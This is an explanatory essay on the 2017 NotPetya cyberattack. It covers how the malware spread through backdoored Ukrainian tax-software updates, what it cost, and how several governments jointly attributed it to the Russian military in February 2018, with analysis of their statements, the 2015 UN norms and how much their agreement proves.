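# NotPetya and the joint public attribution of cyberattacks, and whether the practice could establish breaches of AI red lines

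## What was NotPetya, and what does attribution mean?

NotPetya was destructive malware that spread out of Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and within hours disabled computers at banks, ports, factories and government offices in many countries. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but paying did not bring the files back. In February 2018 several governments publicly blamed the Russian military, though no international court had examined the evidence. Russia denied it. Groups of governments have since used this method many times, jointly naming another state to declare that it broke a rule of conduct in cyberspace. It might also be useful where states agree on limits to AI but have no court to enforce them.

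### How the attack worked

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that companies used to file their taxes. It was one of only two programs approved for companies that worked with the government, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp's (2023) case dossier on the attack. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, said that 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used it.

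Intruders had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc and planted a backdoor, a hidden way to control a computer remotely, in one of the program's ordinary modules. ESET (2017), a Slovak security company, examined that year's updates and found the backdoor in at least three, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. Any customer who installed one of these gave the intruders control of the machine. The backdoor also collected the identity number that every organisation doing business in Ukraine has, so the intruders could tell which organisation's computer they were in. It sent this information to M.E.Doc's own update server in the cookies of routine update checks, so there was no suspicious traffic to an unknown address.

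The intruders seem to have tried something similar on 18 May, when they pushed out different ransomware that infected few machines. ESET guesses that a clean M.E.Doc update, released the day before, caught them by surprise and removed the backdoor from most customers' computers.

After the June attack, M.E.Doc gave Talos's investigators access to its servers, and they reconstructed the day's events from the logs. Someone logged in with an administrator's stolen password, took full control of the update server and changed its settings to forward requests from customers' machines to a second server that the attacker controlled. New infections began at about 09:12 UTC and stopped at about 12:31. The intruder then restored the original settings, and that evening someone wiped the second server.

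NotPetya infected machines through one country's tax software for three hours, but it stopped container ports on other continents because it could spread through a network once inside. It searched the computer's memory for passwords, using a modified version of a freely available tool called Mimikatz, and then used them with Windows' own administration tools to log in to neighbouring machines. US government analysts judged this the most effective method of spread in most cases, according to *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. NotPetya also carried EternalBlue, code that exploits a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had kept EternalBlue for its own use until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017, the same day as the first poisoned M.E.Doc update. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many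 organisations had still not installed it in June, even though WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak in May, had exploited the same flaw.

Organisations that had patched their computers were not protected, because NotPetya could use stolen passwords to reach machines without the flaw (Columbia SIPA, 2022). It could take an administrator's password from one unpatched computer and use it to get into the patched ones.

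NotPetya spread through internal networks and, unlike WannaCry, did not search the internet for new victims. But a multinational's office in Ukraine often shares an internal network with its head office, and other firms had private connections to networks that were already infected. NotPetya spread through these links to companies that had never used M.E.Doc.

On each machine, the malware encrypted files and then, if it had administrator rights, the disk records Windows needs to start and to find files. After a restart, the screen showed a demand for $300 in bitcoin and a long identifier for the victim to send with the payment. In ordinary ransomware, the criminals recover the decryption key from this identifier. The Russian security firm Kaspersky found in *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* that NotPetya's identifier was random data, so the attackers could not extract a key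 from it. Some readers of that post objected that the attackers might have kept a table matching identifiers to keys, but CISA's analysts found no evidence of a relationship between the two. Suiche's *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* independently reached Kaspersky's conclusion that the malware was a wiper, partly because the way it handled the disk's boot record made no sense for a program meant to restore the data.

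The small ransom takings support the same conclusion. The email provider closed the address victims had to write to, and by 4 July the attackers had collected only about $10,000, according to *NotPetya (2017)*, a short case record by Minárik. To get it, they had given up hidden access to most businesses in Ukraine. Talos thought they were unlikely to have done so unless they had, or could get, another way into the networks they cared about most.

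### What it cost

Ukraine suffered most. The attack interrupted banking, power, airport and metro services there, and Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies. Minárik puts the country's share at 80 percent of affected systems. Any early estimate of each country's share is rough, because security firms see mostly their own customers' machines. NotPetya irreversibly encrypted systems in at least 65 countries, according to the Idaho National Laboratory (2025), a US government research centre. Kaspersky's *Schroedinger's Pet(ya)* (2017), written on the day of the attack, lists businesses in Ukraine, Russia and Western Europe as the main targets, and the Russian oil company Rosneft was among the victims. Fortune (2018) reported that the Russian government pointed to infections in Russia when it denied responsibility.

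The best figures for individual companies come from Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, a study by economists at the US Federal Reserve. They searched company filings and some 4,500 newspaper articles for firms that NotPetya had hit directly and found eight listed companies with usable data. Three of them appear in almost every account of the attack:

- Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost about $300 million. It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Fortune gave the same sum as the cost of replacing equipment, but Crosignani and colleagues include lost revenue in it.
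- Merck, the American drug maker, lost about $670 million in 2017, counting lost sales as well as repairs. It later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, a dispute that ended in a settlement, as Paganini (2024), in *Merck settles with insurers regarding a $1.4 billion claim over NotPetya damages*, reported.
- Mondelez, the food company, lost about $180 million, of which $84 million went on investigating and restoring its networks. An earlier count by the Council on Foreign Relations had it at about $150 million.

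The total is much less certain. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp trace the usual figure, more than $10 billion, to the White House, but its statement of February 2018 contains only the phrase "billions of dollars in damage", with no breakdown. Published company losses are far below $10 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations cited a total of $1.2 billion in the months after the attack, and the losses of the eight companies in the Federal Reserve study add up to about $1.8 billion.

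Crosignani and colleagues also found a loss that company reports of direct damage leave out. The eight firms' customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profits because they could not get their goods shipped or their orders filled. Adding the reported direct damage gives roughly $9 billion. The study excluded losses in Ukraine and Russia and at hospitals, government agencies and unlisted firms. So $10 billion is a plausible order of magnitude if it includes knock-on losses, but the public record does not support it as a figure for direct damage alone.

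### Technical, public and legal attribution

People who ask who was behind NotPetya may want the name of a hacking group, an official accusation, or a legal conclusion about a state. The Dutch government distinguished these three kinds of attribution in a 2019 legal position, which appears in *Attribution*, a collection of national views from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE).

Technical attribution is the factual investigation into who probably carried out an operation, and how sure the investigators can be. For NotPetya it began within days. ESET linked the attack to a group that had attacked Ukrainian targets before, which it called TeleBots and other researchers call Sandworm. Investigators compare the traces in infected machines with the tools and habits they know from past incidents. *Attribution* (Bendiek and Schulze, 2021), a study of European Union cyber sanctions, explains why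 this method often identifies only a group. Hackers reuse each other's malware and can plant false clues, and traces on a disk rarely show who gave the orders. Early answers can also be wrong. The 2015 hack of the French broadcaster TV5 Monde at first looked like the work of Islamic State, but investigators later concluded that this was a disguise.

Public attribution is a government's official statement that a named state was responsible for a cyberattack. It depends on technical work and intelligence, but it is a policy decision, and a government with good evidence may keep quiet. Britain says it sometimes attributes attacks publicly and sometimes raises them only with the country concerned. The February 2018 statements against Russia were public attributions. They went much further than ESET, which had linked the attack to a hacking group, because they blamed Russia's armed forces.

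Legal attribution is the conclusion that conduct counts as a state's own under the international law of state responsibility. It would be simple for NotPetya if the governments had their facts right, because they blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and a state is responsible for what its own organs do, even when they exceed their instructions. If the attackers had been private hackers, the accusers would have needed to show that Russia instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopted the attack as its own. Conduct attributed to a state is an internationally wrongful act only if it also breaches an obligation that the state owes under international law.

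Writers don't use these terms consistently. Bendiek and Schulze count criminal charges against individual hackers as legal attribution, while the Dutch definition covers only holding a state responsible. Under the Dutch definition, a government can publicly attribute an attack without making a legal claim, and most of the governments that attributed NotPetya did so. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that only two of the statements condemning the attack, Estonia's and later the European Union's, referred directly to international law.

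### The UN norms of 2015

Governments already had a set of agreed rules against which to measure the attack. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. Savage's *2015 GGE Norms* lists Russia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States among the members. Less than two years before NotPetya, the General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on all states to be guided by it, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

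The norm that best fits NotPetya concerns critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, banking and transport. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* paraphrases it, states should refrain from cyber activity that intentionally damages or impairs such infrastructure. This clearly covers Ukraine's banks, power companies and airports. Maersk and Merck are harder cases because the norm requires the damage to be intentional. Crosignani and colleagues describe the spread beyond Ukraine as inadvertent, whereas Talos thought the attack targeted both Ukraine and the organisations that chose to do business there.

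Another of the 2015 norms is that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that people can trust the products they install. Putting a backdoor in the updates of a country's tax software goes directly against this norm. The text in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021) opens with a broader commitment to cooperate in preventing practices that may threaten international peace and security. States also agreed not to knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, which would have mattered most if the attackers had turned out to be private hackers working from Russia.

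The accusers have duties under the same report. Under norm (b), states should consider "all relevant information" about an incident, including the difficulty of attribution. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this norm to a Russian proposal meant to provide a basis for objecting to later accusations. In their report's section on international law, the experts added that accusations that a state has committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated" (text reproduced in UNIDIR 2019). They did not settle what counts as substantiation or who judges it.

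All 11 norms are voluntary, so ignoring one does not by itself break international law. All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021, which in CSIS's view makes them politically binding. According to the report, as quoted by the Cyber Policy Portal, the norms set standards and "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States". But the experts created no body to make that assessment.

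### Why no court could take the case

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, could have ruled on whether Russia broke international law with NotPetya only if Russia had agreed to the case. Russia denied responsibility and had no reason to agree. The court can hear a case only when both states have accepted its jurisdiction, which they can do by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by making a standing declaration, or by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the court. Russia had made no such declaration and belonged to no treaty on cyber operations with such a clause. When Ukraine sued Russia there in January 2017 over other matters, it had to base its case on two treaties that contained such clauses, one on the financing of terrorism and one on racial discrimination.

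Other institutions offered little more. Russia holds a veto in the UN Security Council. The European Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction Russia still accepted in 2017, rules only on violations of human rights. The International Criminal Court did not need Russia's consent, because Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory. A comment in the ICC Forum argues that NotPetya meets the requirements for prosecution as a war crime. However, the court tries individuals, so it could convict an officer who had been arrested, but it could not hold the Russian state responsible.

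CSIS goes further and doubts that any court could settle who was responsible, since a state accused of this kind of operation would ignore the ruling and dispute the court's right to make it. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a judgment that the losing side ignores can still persuade other governments, which CSIS itself wants accusers to convince. In 2017, however, governments that wanted a finding about NotPetya had to make one themselves, and the United States had already set out a legal basis for doing so. In 2016 it took the position that a state "acts as its own judge of the facts" when it attributes a cyber operation to another state, and that international law generally requires it only to act reasonably on the information it has.

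## Who named Russia in February 2018, and what did they say?

In November 2017, three months before the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, the CIA concluded with "high confidence" that the GRU had created the malware. US intelligence officials described the classified reports to the Washington Post, which published the story in mid-January 2018. The CIA declined to comment, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. TechTarget's *CIA attributes NotPetya attacks to Russian spy agency*, citing the same story, reports that the hackers worked for the GRU's Main Center for Special Technology, also known as Unit 74455.

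This leak was not a public attribution. The officials were anonymous and offered no evidence, and until 15 February the US government made no accusation that Russia needed to answer.

### The order of the statements

Britain was the first to name Russia. Lord Ahmad, the Foreign Office minister for cyber security, said the government held "the Russian Government, specifically the Russian military" responsible (UK Foreign Office, *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*). The Foreign Office issued the statement in English, Russian and Ukrainian, according to the Oman Observer's *A new era of warfare* (2018). IBTimes UK believed this was the first time Britain had directly accused Russia of a specific cyberattack. The defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, used stronger language than the Foreign Office, accusing Russia of "ripping up the rule book" (Thuburn, 2018, *UK blames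 Russian military for 'NotPetya' cyber-attack*).

Denmark, the home of Maersk, also blamed Russia the same day. Its defence minister, Claus Hjort Frederiksen, traced NotPetya "directly back to the Russian state and the Russian military". Motherboard quoted him in an article that still described the US government as silent, so he seems to have spoken first.

The four-sentence White House statement came hours after the British one, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, also published its statement on 15 February. Australia's is dated 16 February, and Estonia's foreign minister condemned the attack the same day. New Zealand's statement came out on the morning of the 16th in Wellington, when it was still the evening of the 15th in London.

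The wording suggests that at least some of these governments had seen each other's texts. Britain described the primary targets as "Ukrainian financial, energy and government sectors" and blamed the malware's "indiscriminate design" for its wider spread. Both phrases also appear in *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*, a statement from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB). New Zealand could have copied them from the published British text, so the overlap doesn't prove joint drafting. But the Australian Government (2018) said it had consulted the United States and the United Kingdom before reaching its judgement.

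### The texts side by side

The statements differ a good deal, though the press mostly treated them as one accusation. The Danish and Estonian rows below come from ministers' remarks in the press, with Estonia's taken from The Baltic Times' *Estonia condemns Russia's cyberattack against Ukraine* (2018). The Canadian row comes from the Communications Security Establishment's own short statement, CSE (2018).

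| Speaker | Who was to blame | How certain | Whose evidence | Rule invoked | Consequence promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Foreign Office | The Russian government, "specifically the Russian military" | "Almost certainly" for the military; no qualifier for the Kremlin | Its own National Cyber Security Centre | None cited, but "disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty" | Only a general aim of "imposing costs" |
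| Danish defence minister | "The Russian state and the Russian military" | No stated level | None mentioned | None | None |
| White House | The Russian military | Stated as fact | None mentioned | None | "International consequences" |
| CSE (Canada) | "Actors in Russia", for developing the malware | "Assesses", with no stated level | Its own assessment | None | None |
| Australian Government | "Russian state sponsored actors" | "Has judged", with no stated level | Its own intelligence agencies, and consultation with the US and UK | None | Only a general strategy to deter and respond |
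| GCSB (New Zealand) | The Russian government, according to its partners | No judgement of its own | Its partners' | None | None |
| Estonian foreign minister | Russia | No stated level | None mentioned; followed the British announcement | Ukraine's sovereignty and international law | None |

Only the British and American statements blamed the Russian military. Australia blamed actors sponsored by the Russian state, and Canada blamed actors in Russia without mentioning the state. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Nations United in Blaming Russia for NotPetya* wrongly reported that all the statements blamed the military. A week later, *Responding to "the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History"* (2018), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, said that the Five Eyes and Denmark had attributed the attack to the GRU. None of the five official texts mentions the GRU, whose alleged role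 was public only because of the January leak. Britain did not publicly tie Unit 74455 to NotPetya until February 2020, according to Bendiek and Schulze.

These differences matter for state responsibility. Russia is automatically responsible for what its armed forces do, but "state sponsored actors" might be private hackers, and an accuser would have to prove their link to the state. "Actors in Russia" might be anyone, and Canada accused those actors only of developing the malware, which leaves open who used it. If the joint accusation covers only what every accuser asserted, it is much weaker than the British or American version.

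IT World Canada's *UK says Russian military to blame for NotPetya malware* called Canada "more nuanced" than Britain at the time. Canadian officials later described the country's 2018 position as firmer than it had been. A minister told Parliament that Canada and its allies had attributed malicious activity to Russia, including, in 2018, the development of NotPetya, according to the record on openparliament.ca. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada expresses concern over pattern of malicious cyber activity by Russian Military* (2020) lists NotPetya among the cases in which Canada had "exposed Russia's responsibility".

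### Which rule, and what consequences?

No government cited a treaty or any of the 2015 UN norms. Among the Five Eyes governments, Britain came closest to making a legal charge when it said that the attack showed "a continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". Sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, is a principle of international law, but Britain did not say that Russia had violated Ukraine's sovereignty or breached an obligation. A lawyer could read the phrase as an accusation of illegality or as a description of Russia's attitude, and Britain did not have to commit itself to either.

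Estonia's foreign minister, Sven Mikser, also said the attack showed disrespect for Ukraine's sovereignty. He was more direct, calling on Russia to follow international law in cyberspace.

Australia and Canada described the damage in terms that resemble the UN norm on critical infrastructure, but neither government mentioned the norm. Australia, for example, condemned an attack on "critical infrastructure and businesses". Andrew Hampton, the head of New Zealand's GCSB, came closer to citing it in an interview for RNZ's *GCSB condemns major cyber attack* (2018). He said that calling out this behaviour made clear that New Zealand expected all countries to comply with appropriate norms, but he did not specify which. ICDS did match the attack to the 2015 text, and concluded that Russia had violated a voluntary norm it had agreed to.

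The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and promised that it would meet with "international consequences". Segal (2018), in *Cyber Week in Review*, pointed out that the other governments' statements contained no such promise. He saw the joint accusation as part of a strategy that American officials had been signalling for a year, in which the US would work with allies to call out and penalise countries that broke agreed cyber norms.

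The White House did not specify the consequences. Members of Congress from both parties were already criticising the administration for not imposing sanctions over Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Kenneth Geers, a security researcher and former US intelligence official, told reporters in a story carried by The Express Tribune that without tangible proof of a response the promise would look "like a real empty promise". Sanctions and criminal charges came later.

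### Who accused Russia, and who supported the accusers?

Published lists of the accusers differ. Segal and ICDS both counted six, the Five Eyes countries and Denmark. The Council on Foreign Relations, where Segal worked, lists seven in its database of cyber operations: Australia, Estonia, Denmark, Lithuania, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. It leaves out Canada and New Zealand. Minárik records official attributions by Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom. Bendiek and Schulze write that the Five Eyes made the attribution and that Denmark, Latvia, Sweden and Finland declared their support for it.

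Much of the disagreement disappears if we count only governments that published their own judgement. Britain, the United States and Australia each blamed the Russian state or people it sponsored. Canada also published a judgement, but it blamed actors in Russia. Denmark's minister accused the Russian state and military in his own words, which puts Denmark closer to the accusers than Bendiek and Schulze's account suggests. However, his reported remarks contain no sign of a separate Danish investigation.

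Estonia is harder to classify. Mikser condemned the attack as Russia's the day after the British announcement, but gave no Estonian assessment. Lithuania's place on the Council's list looks doubtful if it depends on what its deputy defence minister, Edvinas Kerza, said that Thursday. In The Lithuania Tribune's *Disclosed Russian links to NotPetya attack allow compensation claims*, he applauded Britain's decision, called for evidence to be collected, and wanted the guilty parties' assets frozen to compensate victims. He also thought that "a legal precedent is being formed", but no court had ruled, so it was a precedent only in that other governments might copy it.

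New Zealand claimed no evidence of its own. The GCSB announced that its international partners had attributed the attack to the Russian government, and Hampton added, "We support the actions of our cyber security partners". He told RNZ that those partners had "credible intelligence". He also said their conclusion was plausible because the attack was consistent with earlier ones by Russian actors and was aimed at massive disruption in Ukraine, whereas many other attacks are meant to steal information or raise money. Many outside researchers could have given the same reasons. SecurityWeek's *U.S., Canada, Australia Attribute NotPetya Attack to Russia* likewise treated the New Zealand statement as based solely on information from partners. The GCSB may have had more evidence than it mentioned, but outsiders can't count its statement as separate confirmation.

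The same caution applies, less strongly, to the other governments. Australia combined advice from its own agencies with what it learned from the US and UK governments, and did not say how much each contributed. Five Eyes countries routinely share intelligence. So although six governments named Russia, there may have been fewer than six separate investigations, and the public statements don't show how many there were.

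### Britain's two steps

Britain was the only government to show how it went from an intelligence assessment to accusing a state. It did so in two sentences of notes to editors at the bottom of the Foreign Office statement.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security, first assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, a fixed phrase in British intelligence reporting for a very high probability. The government then judged, in view of "the high confidence assessment and the broader context", that "the Russian government – the Kremlin – was responsible".

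The NCSC gave a level of probability for its conclusion about the Russian military, but the government gave none for its conclusion about Russia's political leadership. To get from the first conclusion to the second, the government relied on "the broader context", which it did not explain. It presumably meant things like Russia's conflict with Ukraine and its earlier conduct there, which technical analysts can describe but which don't show who approved this operation.

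The second step mattered politically, though Britain did not need it to hold Russia legally responsible, because the military's conduct already counts as Russia's in law. It ruled out the reading that a military unit had acted without the leadership's backing, and it made clear that ministers had decided to accuse the Kremlin. It also protected the NCSC, which only had to defend a finding about who carried out the attack.

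The wording of the notes seems to have changed. Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* has a version in which the government relied on "the highest level of assessment", while the archived text has "high confidence assessment". These are not equivalent, because "almost certainly" expresses probability, whereas confidence concerns how solid the underlying evidence is.

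The NCSC also published its own statement, preserved in WiredGov's *Russian military 'almost certainly' responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018). It was the most detailed official text from that week, but almost all the detail was about what the malware did. It described the compromised Ukrainian software, the spread through trusted networks and the sham ransom demand, all of which were public knowledge by then. It also mentioned "several indicators" of a high level of planning, research and technical capability.

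This supports the view that a well-resourced attacker wanted to damage Ukraine, but nothing in it connects that attacker to Russia, let alone to the Russian military. The evidence for the central claim therefore stayed secret. The NCSC also wrote, incorrectly, that all the infected machines had missed Microsoft's patches. As CISA had found, NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to reach machines that were up to date. The mistake doesn't bear on who was responsible, but it was in one of the few parts of the British case that outsiders could check.

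### Russia's reply

Russia denied the accusation within hours. Thuburn quotes Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, as calling it "unsubstantiated and groundless" and the continuation of "a Russophobic campaign that is not based on any evidence". Russia again pointed out that Russian companies had been among the victims. In its statement, Britain had already attributed those infections to the malware's indiscriminate design, so they aren't strong evidence for either side.

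The Russian embassy in London argued more specifically that if Britain had concrete evidence, it would have welcomed Russia's offer of consultations on cyber security. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov had proposed to his British counterpart, Boris Johnson, in Moscow on 22 December 2017 that experts from the two countries hold these talks, and Britain had not replied. The state news agency TASS reported the embassy's argument in *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018).

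That inference is weak. A government with good evidence could have good reason to withhold it from the accused, since Russian experts might learn from the evidence how Britain had obtained it. But the embassy was right that the public statements contained no evidence of Russian involvement, and the 2015 UN report, which Britain had helped to write, said that accusations of wrongful acts should be substantiated. Even ICDS, which had no doubt about Russia's guilt and wanted stronger measures against it, wrote that Russia had no reason to change its rhetoric or behaviour as long as nobody presented "hard evidence" publicly.

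### What was new since WannaCry?

The day after the British statement, Maurer (2018) wrote in *No Meeting of Minds in Munich Over Cyberattacks* that governments' willingness to publicly and jointly accuse another state of a cyberattack was a significant shift. He connected this to the collapse of UN talks in June 2017, when a new group of experts failed to agree on a report. He thought governments were now focusing more on holding attackers to account than on writing rules for cyberspace.

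The method was two months old. On 19 December 2017 Lord Ahmad had blamed North Korean actors for WannaCry, the ransomware that hit 300,000 computers in 150 countries that May. According to SecurityWeek, all of the Five Eyes and Japan accused North Korea. The countries played much the same roles as they would in February. Britain relied on an assessment by the NCSC, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017). Canada's CSE described its allies' assessment as "consistent with our analysis". New Zealand cited the work of others, including the United States and Britain, and GCSB's *New Zealand concerned at North Korean cyber activity* contains the same sentence of support for its partners that Hampton would use about NotPetya.

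Britain made a stronger claim about NotPetya than it had about WannaCry. It had considered it "highly likely" that the Lazarus Group, a set of North Korean hackers, was behind WannaCry, but had not formally declared the North Korean government responsible. For NotPetya it said "almost certainly" and added the separate judgement about the Kremlin. Unlike North Korea, which was already isolated, Russia had helped write the 2015 norms and could veto any response by the Security Council. Two European governments outside the Five Eyes, Denmark and Estonia, also joined in this time, although Japan does not appear in any of the published counts.

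Britain said less about international law in February than it had in December, when its WannaCry statement included the sentence "International law applies online as it does offline". The NotPetya statement left that sentence out, though it repeated almost word for word the promise to pursue attackers and impose costs on them.

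## How do governments decide who was responsible, and can others check?

When governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, outsiders could check part of the case. Security firms had published technical links between the attack and hackers who had been striking Ukraine for years. To connect those hackers to the Russian military, the governments relied on intelligence that they kept secret, so everyone else had to decide how far to trust them.

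### From the malware to a group of hackers

Investigators compare traces such as the internet addresses that malware contacts and the digital fingerprints of its files. Clues about the hackers can also help, such as their apparent working hours and their computers' language settings, but Eichensehr (2020) warns in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* that these are fairly easy to fake. She quotes a 2018 guide in which US intelligence officials wrote that almost all successful attributions had come from attackers' mistakes in covering their tracks.

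Three days after NotPetya struck, ESET (2017) explained why it blamed the group it calls TeleBots. Its best evidence was a backdoor that the group had used against Ukrainian financial institutions earlier that year. ESET found signs that someone had also delivered this backdoor through M.E.Doc, probably from the update server that later spread NotPetya. The backdoor received commands from a server with a bank-themed domain name. On the day of the outbreak, someone changed the domain's record to an address that can't be reached from the public internet.

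NotPetya also resembled the group's earlier attacks. Its list of file types to encrypt was very similar to the one in KillDisk, a program TeleBots had used to destroy files in December 2016. In some of those attacks, the hackers had posed as extortionists and demanded 222 bitcoins, then about $250,000, a sum so high that ESET doubted they wanted the money. Early in 2017, they had broken into another Ukrainian software company and used its private connections to enter the networks of several financial institutions.

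These links differ in strength. Anyone can copy a list of file types, and many criminals could break into a software company. The backdoor is stronger evidence because whoever installed it through M.E.Doc had both a TeleBots tool and access to the system that spread NotPetya. Another group could have had both, but it would first have needed to steal or copy the tool.

Six months before NotPetya, ESET (2016) had concluded that TeleBots grew out of BlackEnergy, the group that attacked Ukraine's energy industry in December 2015 and caused power cuts. So by February 2018 anyone could read a published case that the people behind NotPetya had earlier attacked the Ukrainian grid.

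Many accounts of NotPetya now link it to Industroyer, the malware that caused a second blackout in December 2016. Some security companies and journalists had suspected the same group, but nobody published evidence until October 2018, eight months after the governments had made their accusation. ESET (2018) then examined Exaramel, a new backdoor that researchers had caught TeleBots trying to install that April. It showed that Exaramel's code for receiving and carrying out commands closely matched the code in Industroyer's main backdoor. The operators of both also sorted their victims by the security software the victims used. ESET considered a false flag, meaning clues planted to incriminate someone else, or a coincidental sharing of code, and thought both unlikely. The discovery strengthened the case against TeleBots. Intelligence agencies may have known of the connection earlier, but none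 mentioned it in February.

### From the group to the Russian military

ESET attributes attacks to groups, and says that a group's name is often just a label for a cluster of similar code, servers and methods. It does not usually investigate who the people behind a group are, and it refrains from speculating about which state they work for.

Scholars whom Eichensehr cites distinguish the machine that launched an attack from the person at the keyboard and from whoever gave the orders. Identifying one can provide clues to the next, but each step needs a different kind of evidence. Server logs may identify a machine, but to find out who employs the person using it, an agency may need intercepted messages, an informant or access to the attackers' own computers. None of the governments that accused Russia disclosed whether it had such evidence.

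Motive helped to narrow the list of suspects. Russia was in conflict with Ukraine, and the attackers had chosen software that hardly anyone outside Ukraine used. That makes Russia a much more likely culprit than a state with no quarrel with Ukraine. But motive can't show which Russian agency was involved, and anyone who wanted to frame Russia would have picked the same target.

Governments then made a political decision to go public, and its timing had little to do with new findings. Ukraine's security service had blamed Russia's "special services" on 1 July 2017, four days after the attack, and the CIA had reached its own conclusion by November. According to Eichensehr, the White House had planned to make its announcement at the same time as Britain, but delayed it because of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The UK Foreign Office presented the decision to go public as a signal that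 Britain and its allies would not tolerate such attacks.

### What "almost certainly" means

Intelligence analysts use fixed phrases for probability so that readers interpret them the same way. In the 2025 version of the UK government's published scale, "almost certain" means roughly 95 percent to just under 100 percent. "Highly likely", the phrase Britain used when it attributed WannaCry to North Korean hackers, means about 80 to 90 percent. American analysts use a similar scale, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. On the ODNI scale, "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent.

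When the NCSC assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, it allowed up to about a one-in-twenty chance that someone else was. That is a strong judgement about a single case, but a government that made twenty accusations, each with a one-in-twenty chance of error, should expect about one to be wrong.

Analysts rate their confidence in the evidence separately from the probability that a conclusion is true. An analyst who relies on one well-placed informant might think it 95 percent probable that Russia was responsible and still have low confidence, because a single new report could overturn that view. Britain used both measures in October 2018, when the government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* gave the NCSC's assessment "with high confidence that the GRU was almost certainly responsible". According to the same document, Britain attributed NotPetya to the GRU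 in February 2018, but the February statement named only the Russian military.

American officials sometimes blur the distinction between analysts' confidence and legal proof. Their 2018 guide defines high confidence as evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative", which sounds like the test in a criminal trial. Eichensehr doubts that intelligence analysts and judges mean the same thing by those words, and no court reviews how the analysts use them.

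Outsiders also cannot judge how reliable the phrases have been, because few cyberattacks ever get a definitive answer against which to score the analysts. Weather forecasts can be scored by counting how often it rained on days given a 95 percent chance of rain. Britain's internal safeguards include standards published by PHIA (2025), the office that oversees professional standards in British intelligence assessment. They require analysts to work free of political influence and to give full references for their judgements. A colleague with access to the secret files can follow those references, but a foreign government without that access has only the conclusion.

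### How much does agreement prove?

When governments name a culprit together, they encourage the public to treat the number of governments as evidence. That number is stronger evidence if each government investigated separately, as an invented example shows.

Suppose five assessors examine an attack. Each names Russia with probability 0.9 if Russia did it and with probability 0.1 if someone else did. Before any of them reports, the odds that Russia did it are even. If one assessor names Russia, that multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so they become 9 to 1.

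If all five worked independently, each accusation multiplies the odds by 9, giving 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 59,049 to 1. If only one assessor investigated and the other four repeated its conclusion, the odds stay at 9 to 1, because the four would have named Russia whenever the investigator did, rightly or wrongly.

| How the five came to name Russia | Odds that Russia did it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
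| Five independent investigations | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |
| Two independent investigations, which the other three repeated | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| One investigation, which the other four repeated | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Five separate investigations, with a 5% chance that one deception fools them all | About 12 to 1 | 92% |

The last row matters most for cyberattacks. In it, all five assessors do their own work, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that a shared error, such as a planted clue, makes them all name Russia whoever did it. The probability that all five name Russia is then about 0.61 if Russia is guilty (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9⁵) and about 0.05 if it is innocent. The ratio is only about 12, so even this small risk of shared error removes almost all the value of the four extra investigations.

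The joint attribution of February 2018 looks closer to the result of one investigation than of five. Of the governments that spoke out, only Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada seem to have made their own assessments, and those four routinely share intelligence. The governments have never said whether the British and American investigations were substantially separate. If they were, the odds in the example would be 81 to 1, which is good evidence.

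Ukraine had better access to infected machines than any of them, and its security service reached its conclusion within days. But Ukraine was in conflict with Russia and might well have blamed Russia on weaker evidence. In the example's terms, its chance of wrongly naming Russia was higher than 0.1, so its accusation should move the odds less.

Motive is a less obvious source of overlap between the agencies' assessments. If every agency reasons partly from Russia's hostility to Ukraine, someone who treats the assessments as independent counts that one fact several times.

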